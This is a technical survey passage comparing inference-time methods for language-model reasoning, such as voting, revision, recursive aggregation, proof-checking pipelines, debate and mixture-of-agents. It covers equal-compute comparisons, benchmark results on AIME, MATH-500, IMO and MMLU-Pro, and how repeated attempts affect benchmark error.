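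The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Majority voting over 128 samples failed on nine of the 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, and parallel chains solved five of those nine. The table compares single-sample accuracy on these five questions with average accuracy over the last ten rounds.

| Question | Single samples | Last ten rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
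| Side of a hexagon (2024) | 18.1% | 80.2% |
| Circles in a triangle (2024) | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Sequence of fractions (2025) | 7.5% | 40.2% |
| Regions of a disk (2025) | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Distances in a pentagon (2025) | 0.0% | 25.2% |

On the last three questions, most answers were still wrong, but the wrong answers varied enough that the correct one was the most common. On the four questions the method failed to solve, accuracy in the last ten rounds was at most 6%.

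Across all questions, the average accuracy of a chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025. These averages are still slightly below the accuracy of a single call to the full DeepSeek-R1. Voting among the chains beat the larger model but used far more calls.

Each chain takes one initial call and two more per round, so 64 chains of 80 rounds take 10,304 calls per question, about 80 times as many as the 128-call vote. The paper estimates that an 80-round process uses about 10 million tokens, which is consistent with a single chain in which nearly every call reaches the 64,000-token limit. At that rate, all 64 chains could use over 600 million tokens. Ten rounds would take about 1,300 calls, and on most of the five questions the vote improved quickly within those rounds.

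The paper has no baseline that uses the same amount of compute, though a larger vote would probably not help on some of these questions. For example, none of the 128 samples for the pentagon question was right, but the vote on the hexagon question may have been close.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used shorter chains. They drew eight samples and put each through four rounds of three calls: one to continue or rewrite the solution, one to criticise it and one to correct it. They then chose among the eight final answers by vote. The table gives their results on MATH-500, where a 32-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of eight samples.

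| Model | One answer | Vote of 8 | Best of 8 | Vote of 8 after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 49.8% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8% | 59.2% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

All the sampling methods started from eight samples, but the version with revision made 104 calls to the model and the plain vote made 8. To account for this, Bilal and colleagues estimated computation as twice the number of parameters times the number of input and output tokens, then divided the extra accuracy by the extra computation. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 17.1 points over the plain vote per thousand extra TFLOPs (a TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations), and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 2.1.

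This ratio is positive for any method that raises accuracy by using more computation, even if voting over more samples would have raised it more. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare the methods at equal computation. If eight samples take eight times the computation of one, their figures imply that revision used about 6 times as much computation as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21 to 34 times as much for the other models.

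The critiques also contributed little to the largest gain. Without them, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%, keeping 26 of the 29 points it had gained over the plain vote. Most of the improvement therefore came from continuing and rewriting the solution, which would help a model whose first answers were often unfinished or unreadable. For some models and rounds, the corrections made more individual answers wrong than they fixed, but voting limited the effect on accuracy.

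### Writing a new answer from several drafts

A system can also show the model several drafts and ask it to write a better answer. The new answer can reuse a correct step from a draft whose final answer is wrong. In one example, a small model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1. Only one of its four drafts used the fact that no even number ends in 1. The model reused this step in its new solution, had only products of 3s and 7s left to check, and found 1 + 21 + 81 = 103.

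The example comes from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes *N* independent answers.
2. The system draws *K* of them at random, and the model reads these and writes an improved answer. It does this *N* times, with a new draw each time.
3. The *N* new answers replace the old ones, and step 2 repeats.
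4. After *T* steps, the system returns one of the answers at random.

With *K* = 1, this is ordinary revision. Drawing small random groups from a larger set keeps the prompts short enough for the model to process well. It also keeps the drafts varied, because a mistake the model adopts in one group doesn't immediately spread to the others.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 16 answers, groups of four and ten steps.

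| Test | One answer | Ten rounds of revision | Vote of 160 | One answer from four drafts | Ten steps of aggregation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Games and planning | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| Programming | 49.6% | 51.4% | – | 51.9% | 56.7% |
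| Graduate-level multiple choice | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

Aggregation was more accurate than voting on four of the five tests where voting was possible. It answered about one and a half more questions correctly out of 30 on AIME, averaged over four runs, and nearly four more on HMMT. Voting was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy rose steadily over the steps on nearly every test, but on the pattern puzzles it fell after the fifth step. Reading two drafts instead of one raised accuracy the most, and reading more than three added little on most tests.

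Coverage helps explain these results. On the mathematics tests, the coverage of the 16 answers stayed roughly constant, while the accuracy of a typical answer rose towards it. The model was mostly spreading correct answers that were already in the set, including some too rare to win a vote. A larger set contains more correct answers but needs more steps to spread them. In programming, coverage fell by 6% to 8% over the steps, so the process also lost some correct programs.

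Venkatraman and colleagues compared their method with a vote that generated the same number of answers, 160, but used fewer tokens, because each aggregation call also has to read four drafts. If all drafts have the same length and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, an aggregation call costs 1.8 times as much as a plain one, and the whole procedure costs about 1.7 times as much as the vote. Raising the vote to 275 samples would make the costs equal but would probably add little accuracy, because the winning answer has usually stopped changing by then. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that aggregation can beat voting at a similar cost, at least for a small model on hard mathematics. The comparison with revision is much less closely matched, since ten rounds of revising one answer take only about ten calls.

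*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Lovish Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025; Aman Madaan led the work on Self-Refine) describes a related method called Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, then either summarises them, noting where they agree and contradict each other, or selects the best few. Only this material carries over to the next round, so the prompt doesn't grow from round to round. One schedule has 16 drafts in the first round, 8 in the second and 4 in the third, followed by a single final answer.

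With OpenAI's o3-mini, a single call scored 76.9% on AIME 2024, revising one draft scored 81.5%, and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 86.7%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 73.5%, 77.1% and 82.9%. The comparison allowed about 49,000 tokens on the path to the final answer and didn't count drafts off that path, so it matched waiting time but not total compute. Even the waiting times may have differed, because the setup limited a single o3-mini call to 26,624 tokens.

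The result was different when both methods had the same total number of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 442,000 tokens, 17 rounds of revising one draft scored 90.4% on AIME 2024, and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6%. The parallel method was hardly more accurate, but it was faster, with only 172,000 tokens in sequence. Both token totals are multiples of the 24,576-token limit on thinking in each call, so they seem to be the tokens allowed rather than the tokens used. With o3-mini, the parallel method was also more accurate for the same total number of tokens. The study didn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show whether either method beats plain sampling.

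Accuracy depends heavily on what the model passes on between rounds. At the highest thinking limit on AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5% when it summarised the drafts and 72.1% when the next round received two drafts chosen at random. Passing on only wrong drafts sharply reduced accuracy, much as in the experiments on contextual drag, and the drop was larger for o3-mini than for Gemini.

Correct first drafts don't always lead to a correct final answer. On two hard questions, 3 of Gemini's 32 first drafts were right. Gemini then answered one of the questions correctly in 10 of 16 runs and the other in only 3 of 16. On two other questions, all the first drafts and final answers were wrong.

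Training can improve a model's ability to combine drafts, but ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B worse at recursive aggregation on four of five tests, because it rewarded only answers written from scratch. When the training prompts also included sets of drafts, the model scored higher on four of the five tests than it had before training. Similar training for Parallel-Distill-Refine raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by about five points on each AIME exam.

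### Repairing until a strict checker accepts

Voting is no more use for mathematical proofs than for essays or programs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six proof problems worth seven points each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write proofs and check them:

1. The model writes a solution.
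2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. With a different prompt, it checks every step and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument.
4. It can review this list and delete unfounded complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and stops if serious errors persist. The number of calls depends on the problem. A successful run takes at least seven calls: a draft, an improvement and five checks. Each failed check adds two or three calls. Huang and Yang also repeat the whole procedure from new drafts until one run succeeds.

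With each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had earlier given the same models 32 attempts per problem and had each model select its best attempt. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. Selecting from 32 attempts is a much stronger baseline than a single answer, but the two methods were not compared at the same token budget.

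Some of the gain may come from a larger thinking budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft, so the second call let it continue unfinished work. In the first experiments, Gemini also received hints for two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. It later solved both without hints, using more compute. MathArena ran the pipeline on a 2025 university competition, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. This is good independent evidence that the pipeline works, but it doesn't show that the pipeline works better than sampling with the same compute.

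The pipeline also needs a model that can check its own work. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* tested the pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it solved only two of the nine hard AIME questions, compared with five for parallel chains. That version of the pipeline stopped after ten failed checks in a row, which often ended the search too early.

The other danger is accepting a wrong answer. A wrong solution that passes each check with probability 0.7 will pass five independent checks 17% of the time. If the model's chance of repairing the solution in a round is 17% or less, a run that starts with a wrong solution is at least as likely to end with a wrong answer as with a right one.

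DeepSeekMath-V2 addressed this weakness by training models to write proofs, to check them, and to check the checks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the first round, the three versions together write 384 proofs of a problem, and two of them each judge every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. If no proof passes, the system generates 192 revisions from up to 16 of the best proofs and the criticisms of them. The first round can take 6,528 calls and each later round 3,264, for a maximum of about 29,400 per problem over eight rounds.

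At IMO 2026, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the others. The run generated 2.31 billion tokens, but all the submitted proofs appeared within the first 707 million. The first problem took fewer than 6 million tokens to solve.

Moshkov and colleagues also measured progress by round on 30 olympiad-level problems, most of them new, worth 210 points in total. A panel of models from other developers graded the proofs. All rows except the last count only proofs that the system's own checker accepted.

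| After round | Best single version | All three versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 82 | 160 |
| 3 | 109 | 167 |
| 4 | 137 | 167 |
| 8 | 152 | 167 |
| 8, plus the best unaccepted proofs | 180 | 188 |

With all three versions, a single round of revision brought most of the improvement.

In an audit of 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases, the strict acceptance rule rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs and accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones. Allowing two of the 16 judgments to fall short reduced rejections of correct proofs to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%. The strict rule is the better choice here because a false acceptance ends the search, while a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the model can revise it or the system can submit it at the end.

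Repeated checks can all miss the same mistake. Of the 25 accepted proofs in the audit, 23 earned full marks and one lost a point over a minor detail. The remaining proof had passed every check, including eight by the third version of the model, even though there is a counterexample to its result.

In the study's first-round experiments, which come closest to an equal-compute comparison, adding attempts by a differently trained version of the model helped much more than adding attempts by the same version. Doubling one version's attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139 and used 1.59 billion tokens for proof writing. Adding 64 attempts by the other version instead raised the score to 159 and used 1.55 billion.

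There was no such matched test for revision. The best single version reached 180 points after eight rounds, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and up to 64 checks of each proof. If every further doubling of plain samples added four points, 1,024 samples would reach only about 147. Revision probably found proofs that sampling would have missed, but the estimate of 147 is weak because it extrapolates from a single doubling.

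### Heavier modes in commercial products

Several developers sell versions of their models that use more computation per question, including Gemini Deep Think, Grok-4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro. Huang and Yang wanted to try them in their pipeline, but in 2025 none was available to automated programs, and users couldn't turn off web search. Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from 2026, uses Deep Think within a larger loop to generate, verify and revise solutions.

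Venkatraman and colleagues compared recursive aggregation with one of these modes, Gemini 3 Deep Think, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Aggregation raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3%. This beat Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost, even though the drafts contained only summaries of the model's reasoning because Google's service hides the full text. The two systems use different models, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to the method alone. The method's own baseline on this test was a single chain of revisions and did not include a vote among plain samples.

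## Which method wins when each spends the same

Almost any method that makes extra calls can beat a single call, because drawing more samples and voting raises accuracy even without critique, rewriting or discussion. A gain over one call therefore shows that the extra tokens helped, but not that the method used them better than plain voting would have.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent methods, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers. The multi-agent method beat a single answer at temperature 0 in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared or became losses when the baseline was repeated sampling.

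Comparing a method with voting can be useful even if their token counts don't match exactly. If the vote is at least as accurate and uses no more tokens, the method adds nothing on that test. If the method beats a vote that uses at least as many tokens, it is better than that vote. But if it beats a vote that uses fewer tokens, the result doesn't show which would be better with equal tokens. *Refining Over Resampling* has this problem, because its revision took 104 calls and the vote took 8.

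### A baseline from one pool of samples

Running a separate vote to match the cost of every method would be expensive. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, used a single pool of samples instead:

1. Draw 16 independent answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, and record the length of each.
2. To simulate a vote of *N*, pick *N* of the 16 at random, find the most common answer and add up the tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
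3. Do the same for several values of *N* from 1 to 16. This gives a curve of voting accuracy against tokens.
4. Measure how many tokens the competing method generates per question, including critiques and any other text that the user never sees.
5. Read the voting accuracy at that cost from the curve, using a straight line between the two nearest points.

Picking *N* answers from the pool is equivalent to drawing *N* fresh ones, so the eight vote sizes Mirzaei used need only 16 answers per question instead of 52. The straight lines lie slightly below a curve that flattens out, which gives the competing method a small advantage.

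Self-Refine generated 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 question with a 7-billion-parameter model. One sample averaged 536 tokens, so it is fair to compare Self-Refine with a vote over about 4.9 samples.

### Seven methods against the vote

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Huang and colleagues had controlled what information a model received when revising, and Mirzaei also controlled how many tokens it spent. The seven methods were:

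- a single chain of thought
- Plan-and-Solve, where the model writes a plan before solving the problem
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and rewriting
- Reflexion, where the model judges its answer and, if it thinks the answer is wrong, writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again, up to three times
- a forced version of Reflexion that always makes three more attempts
- best-of-8, where the model reads eight of its own answers and picks one
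- debate among three copies of the model over two rounds.

The two smaller models ran all seven methods and the largest ran four, each on both tests, giving 36 comparisons with voting at equal cost. No method was significantly better than voting in any comparison. Voting was significantly better in ten, and the other 26 showed no significant difference. All ten significant losses came from Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8, and all three scored below the vote for every model on both tests. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with each method's accuracy followed by that of a vote at the same cost.

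| Method | GSM8K, method / vote | MATH-500, method / vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought | 88.7% / 90.1% | 66.7% / 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 88.7% / 92.3% | 66.7% / 73.0% |
| Forced Reflexion | 87.3% / 92.9% | 63.3% / 73.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 90.7% / 93.2% | 71.3% / 73.7% |

On MATH-500, Self-Refine scored 6.3 points lower than voting, and forced Reflexion scored 10.1 points lower. Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought on both tests, and in three of the four tests with smaller models. So it lost mainly because its rewrites brought no net improvement, while spending the same tokens on voting did.

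Voting did better in 30 of the 36 comparisons, but the individual results are less certain than this overall pattern. Mirzaei corrected for multiple comparisons separately for each model and test. With a correction across all 36, only two losses to voting remain significant: best-of-8 with the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 (14.1 points) and forced Reflexion with the largest model on the same test. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so it may have missed a small advantage for some method.

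Part of the vote's advantage on MATH-500 came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call. The limit sometimes cut off long solutions before the final answer, which counts as an error for a method that relies on one response but hardly affects a vote. Mirzaei repeated the analysis for the largest model on the 109 questions that every method had answered. Self-Refine's loss shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below the vote to 2.7 above it (*p* = 0.024). This analysis is also biased, because those 109 questions were easier than the full set.

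The results also apply only to mathematics problems with a single final answer. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where voting has no most common answer to return, so the alternative to revision may be one arbitrarily chosen sample.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-8 can be compared with voting more directly, because both can use the same eight samples. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the model's choice, followed by the vote's accuracy.

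| Model | GSM8K, choice / vote | MATH-500, choice / vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% / 79.3% | 46.7% / 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% / 92.7% | 71.3% / 72.7% |

Voting was up to 17.3 points better for the smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, and neither was significant.

The gap narrowed because the larger model usually chose the same answer as the vote. On GSM8K, the choice and the vote differed on 30 of 150 questions for the smallest model and on 8 for the largest. When they differed and one of them was right, the largest model's choice was correct only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Those percentages come from very few questions, but they would have to exceed 50% for the model's judgement to beat the vote. A more basic problem for the smallest model was that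 it picked the first of the eight answers about three quarters of the time.

Self-judgement failed in a different way in the ordinary version of Reflexion. The smallest model judged all its first answers correct, so it never tried again. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K with Reflexion, against 70.1% with voting at the same low budget, but the higher score didn't come from revision. Anyone testing a loop with its own stopping rule should record how often the loop runs.

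### What 16 times the tokens buys

Mirzaei's voting curves also show how quickly the benefit of extra samples shrinks.

| Model | Test | One sample | Vote of 16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 80.9% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 93.4% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% | 55.8% | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% | 69.3% | 13.6 |
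| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% | 74.4% | 6.5 |

For the largest model on GSM8K, voting over 16 samples used 16 times the tokens of a single sample and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, 3.1 of which came by the eighth sample. Over 1,000 questions, going from one sample to eight would add about 31 correct answers for 2 million more tokens, or roughly 64,000 tokens per added answer. Going from eight to 16 would add about two more for another 2.3 million tokens, or over a million each.

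### Debate

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, for one or more rounds. The final answer is usually the most common one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies with a vote on the same copies' first answers. The vote always takes fewer calls, because the debate starts with those first answers and then adds more rounds. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, including arithmetic, medical knowledge and common sense.

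| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Best form of debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Debate did better on some individual tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, it scored 85.7% on common-sense questions, compared with 83.0% for the vote.

Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a simple model of debate. Each copy starts with some belief in every possible answer and believes an answer more each time another copy gives that answer. If the copies are right 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers each one reads are right, so its average belief in the right answer stays at 60%. Debate makes the copies agree more but doesn't make them more accurate on average.

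More agreement between copies of a model can make their majority vote less accurate. On a question with two possible answers, five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If a debate makes all five agree but leaves their average accuracy at 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time. This calculation leaves out the main reason for debate, which is that a good argument from one copy can lead another to correct its mistake.

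Debates also cost more than the number of calls suggests, because the copies have to read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of plain samples that use as many tokens as a debate among *K* copies over *T* rounds:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call. Each copy reads only the other copies' latest answers. With a 200-token question and 300-token answers, *r* is 0.6. Five copies debating for two rounds then make ten calls but use as many tokens as 22 samples. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, the debate costs as much as 13.5 samples.

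Reading other copies' messages can also leave less room for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debates in which the question, the other copies' messages and the new reasoning had to fit within a fixed token limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and 300-token messages, a copy working alone has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, while a copy that reads five messages has 300. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the limit was high.

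A single long chain of thought can also compete with these methods. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela compared one copy of a model with five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts, giving each the same total number of thinking tokens. The single copy was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

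Tran and Kiela argue that a message between copies of a model can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. A single copy that sees all of that text and uses it perfectly should therefore do at least as well as several copies. Real models often don't use the text perfectly, especially when it is long or full of irrelevant material, and in those cases dividing the work among copies may help.

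### A result in favour of several agents

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a paper from a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They compared voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer independently, the next layer of copies reads all those answers and writes new ones, and after the last layer one call combines the results. This resembles recursive aggregation, except that every call reads all the answers from the previous layer.

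The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The table gives each method's best result at up to about 20 times the cost of a single call.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Single call | – | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

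Self-refinement was less accurate than a single call, which agrees with Mirzaei's results. But debate and mixture-of-agents beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

The studies measure compute differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time on eight graphics processors. By their formulas, an input token takes about a twelfth as long as an output token, because the processors can handle many input tokens at once but must reload the model's weights for each step of output. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study counts input and output tokens equally, which makes methods that involve a lot of reading appear to use much more compute. This can't explain the disagreement with Mirzaei, who didn't count input tokens at all and still found debate 2.3 to 5.6 points below the vote.

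Model size is a more likely reason for that disagreement. Mirzaei ran debates only with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which were poor at recognising good answers, and a 70-billion-parameter model may learn more from reading several attempts. The tasks also differ, since wrong answers can spread across fewer options in multiple-choice questions than in mathematics problems. Another difference, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that each copy in the workshop study had its own context, so reading other answers didn't reduce the space left for reasoning.

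But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used MMLU-Pro, with a different open model and equal total tokens, and found that debate scored 1.5 points below voting and mixture-of-agents did no better than voting. The task alone therefore doesn't determine which method wins.

Some of the workshop study's gains may be due to chance. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the methods had answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the 2.7-point difference would be about 4 points. They answered the same questions, so a paired test might be more conclusive, but the study doesn't report one. It also tested many more settings for debate and mixture-of-agents than for voting, and the best of many noisy results tends to be too high. Two other results support the finding. Mixture-of-agents also did well on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and recursive aggregation beat voting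 at a similar cost in experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues.

Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting for small budgets. Mixture-of-agents isn't practical below about three times the cost of a single call, and it achieved most of its gain at five times the cost. In debates, adding copies of the model helped more reliably than adding rounds.

### Which tasks and models gain

The same study sorted its MMLU-Pro questions into easy, medium and hard groups by how often the model solved them in 20 single calls. At 15 to 20 times the cost of one call, average accuracy across the methods rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. Some of the gain on hard questions may be regression to the mean, since a question can end up in that group partly through bad luck.

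*Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with best-of-*N*, mixture-of-agents and revision on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA, without an outside checker. Voting beat nearly every other method for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and most of them for Qwen2.5-72B, which has no reasoning training. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, revision beat voting on all three tests. The model in the workshop study was the same size, so large models without reasoning training may sometimes gain from reading their earlier answers. The evidence is thin, though, because the revision methods were run only once.

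Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) covered a wider range of tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They tested nine models on eight sets of problems, including mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes and route-finding. To measure how much repeated calls could help with ideal feedback, they assumed a perfect checker for parallel samples. For sequential calls, the model revised its wrong answers using feedback from a critic that knew the right answer but didn't reveal it.

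GPT-4o did better with parallel calls than sequential ones on AIME 2025, but sequential calls worked better on an easy set of travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of points. This may be because GPT-4o was better at finding flaws in a short route than in a mathematical argument. With up to 256 parallel calls or 32 sequential ones, its accuracy on the easy set rose from 42% to 95%, close to that of the reasoning model o1, but it barely improved on a hard set. On AIME, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of calls doubled.

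On the route problems, users can get the gain from parallel calls in practice, because a program can measure every valid route and keep the shortest. AIME has no such test, so a user without the answer key would get much less than the measured gain.

Balachandran and colleagues also compared the best of five answers from the weakest model with the average single answer from the strongest. The difference was only 3.5 points on GPQA and 5.5 on a test of spatial reasoning, but large on the route problems, logic puzzles and mathematics. Both small differences came from multiple-choice tests, where random guessing can produce a high best-of-five score, so they are weak evidence that a better checker would let a weak model match a strong one.

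### A stronger model or more calls

Money for extra calls could instead pay for a better model. In Mirzaei's results, all three Qwen models answered the same questions. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% with a vote over 16 samples, below the 90.1% that the 7-billion-parameter model scored with one sample. The smallest model scored 80.9% with a vote over 16 samples, below the 84.4% that the 3-billion-parameter model scored with one.

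On MATH-500, voting let a smaller model match a larger one, but only with several times as much computation. The largest model scored 67.9% with one sample. The middle model scored 66.4% with about nine samples and 69.3% with 16, so it needed between about nine and 16 to match the largest. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens generated, that is about four to seven times the computation of a single call to the largest model. The smallest model needed 16 samples, and about eight times the computation, to match one sample from the middle model.

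Wunderlich and colleagues found an even larger gap on MMLU-Pro. No method raised Llama 3.1 8B to 53% accuracy, while a single call to the 70B version scored 64.3%. They compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have harmed the smaller one more. In a mixture-of-agents where the small model wrote the drafts and the large one wrote the final answer, accuracy was 52.9%, more than 11 points below the large model alone. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 69.6%.

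Reasoning training can make a difference similar to that of model size. In *Think Deep, Think Fast*, no method brought the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B up to the level of the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even with very large budgets. The ordinary model was a reasonable choice only when the budget was too small for the distilled model to finish its reasoning.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined the same trade-off across many models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models trained with a tenth of the compute need 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these two token counts differ by a factor of 14. The counts also come from different models using different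 amounts of reasoning, so they don't measure the effect of repeated calls.

A comparison of two related models from OpenAI is easier to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B, trained with nine times as much computation as GPT-OSS-20B, scored higher at every token budget. Each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but extra tokens helped the smaller model more on a test of using tools in conversation.

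Calling a weaker model repeatedly makes most sense when a good checker is available and the model sometimes solves the problem. Both conditions held in *Large Language Monkeys*, where five attempts by a cheap model beat one by a more expensive model on programming tasks. Without a checker, the choice depends first on price. If the stronger model costs three times as much per answer, the weaker model has to match its accuracy by voting over three answers.

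### Why more attempts barely sharpen a benchmark average

Many of the comparisons above have wide margins of error. Running every question again narrows them less than one might expect, because repeated attempts at a question share its difficulty. A second attempt at a very hard question usually fails like the first, so it adds little information about how the model would do on other questions.

Bay and Yearick measure this with a formula from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If a tester makes *n* attempts at each question, they are worth

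$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

attempts at separate questions. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question. It is 0 if all questions are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

In the samples that Brown and colleagues released, ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same question, was between 0.41 and 0.61. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, it was 0.48, so two attempts per question are equivalent to 1.35 independent attempts, ten to 1.88, and 10,000 to 2.08.

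The standard error of the average, for *M* questions and an overall accuracy of *s*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{M\,n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

This model was right 27% of the time on 128 questions. The table shows the standard error for different ways of testing it, assuming any added questions have the same mix of difficulty.

| Questions | Attempts per question | Total calls | Standard error, in points |
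|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 3.9 |
| 128 | 10 | 1,280 | 2.9 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 1,280,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 | 1.2 |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the error far more than making ten times as many attempts per question, though both take the same number of calls. Even 10,000 attempts per question can't make up for having only 128 questions.

The ρ in the formula comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between questions. Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of about 0.0007 between repeated samples on a single question, so those samples are close to independent and the formula doesn't limit what voting can achieve.

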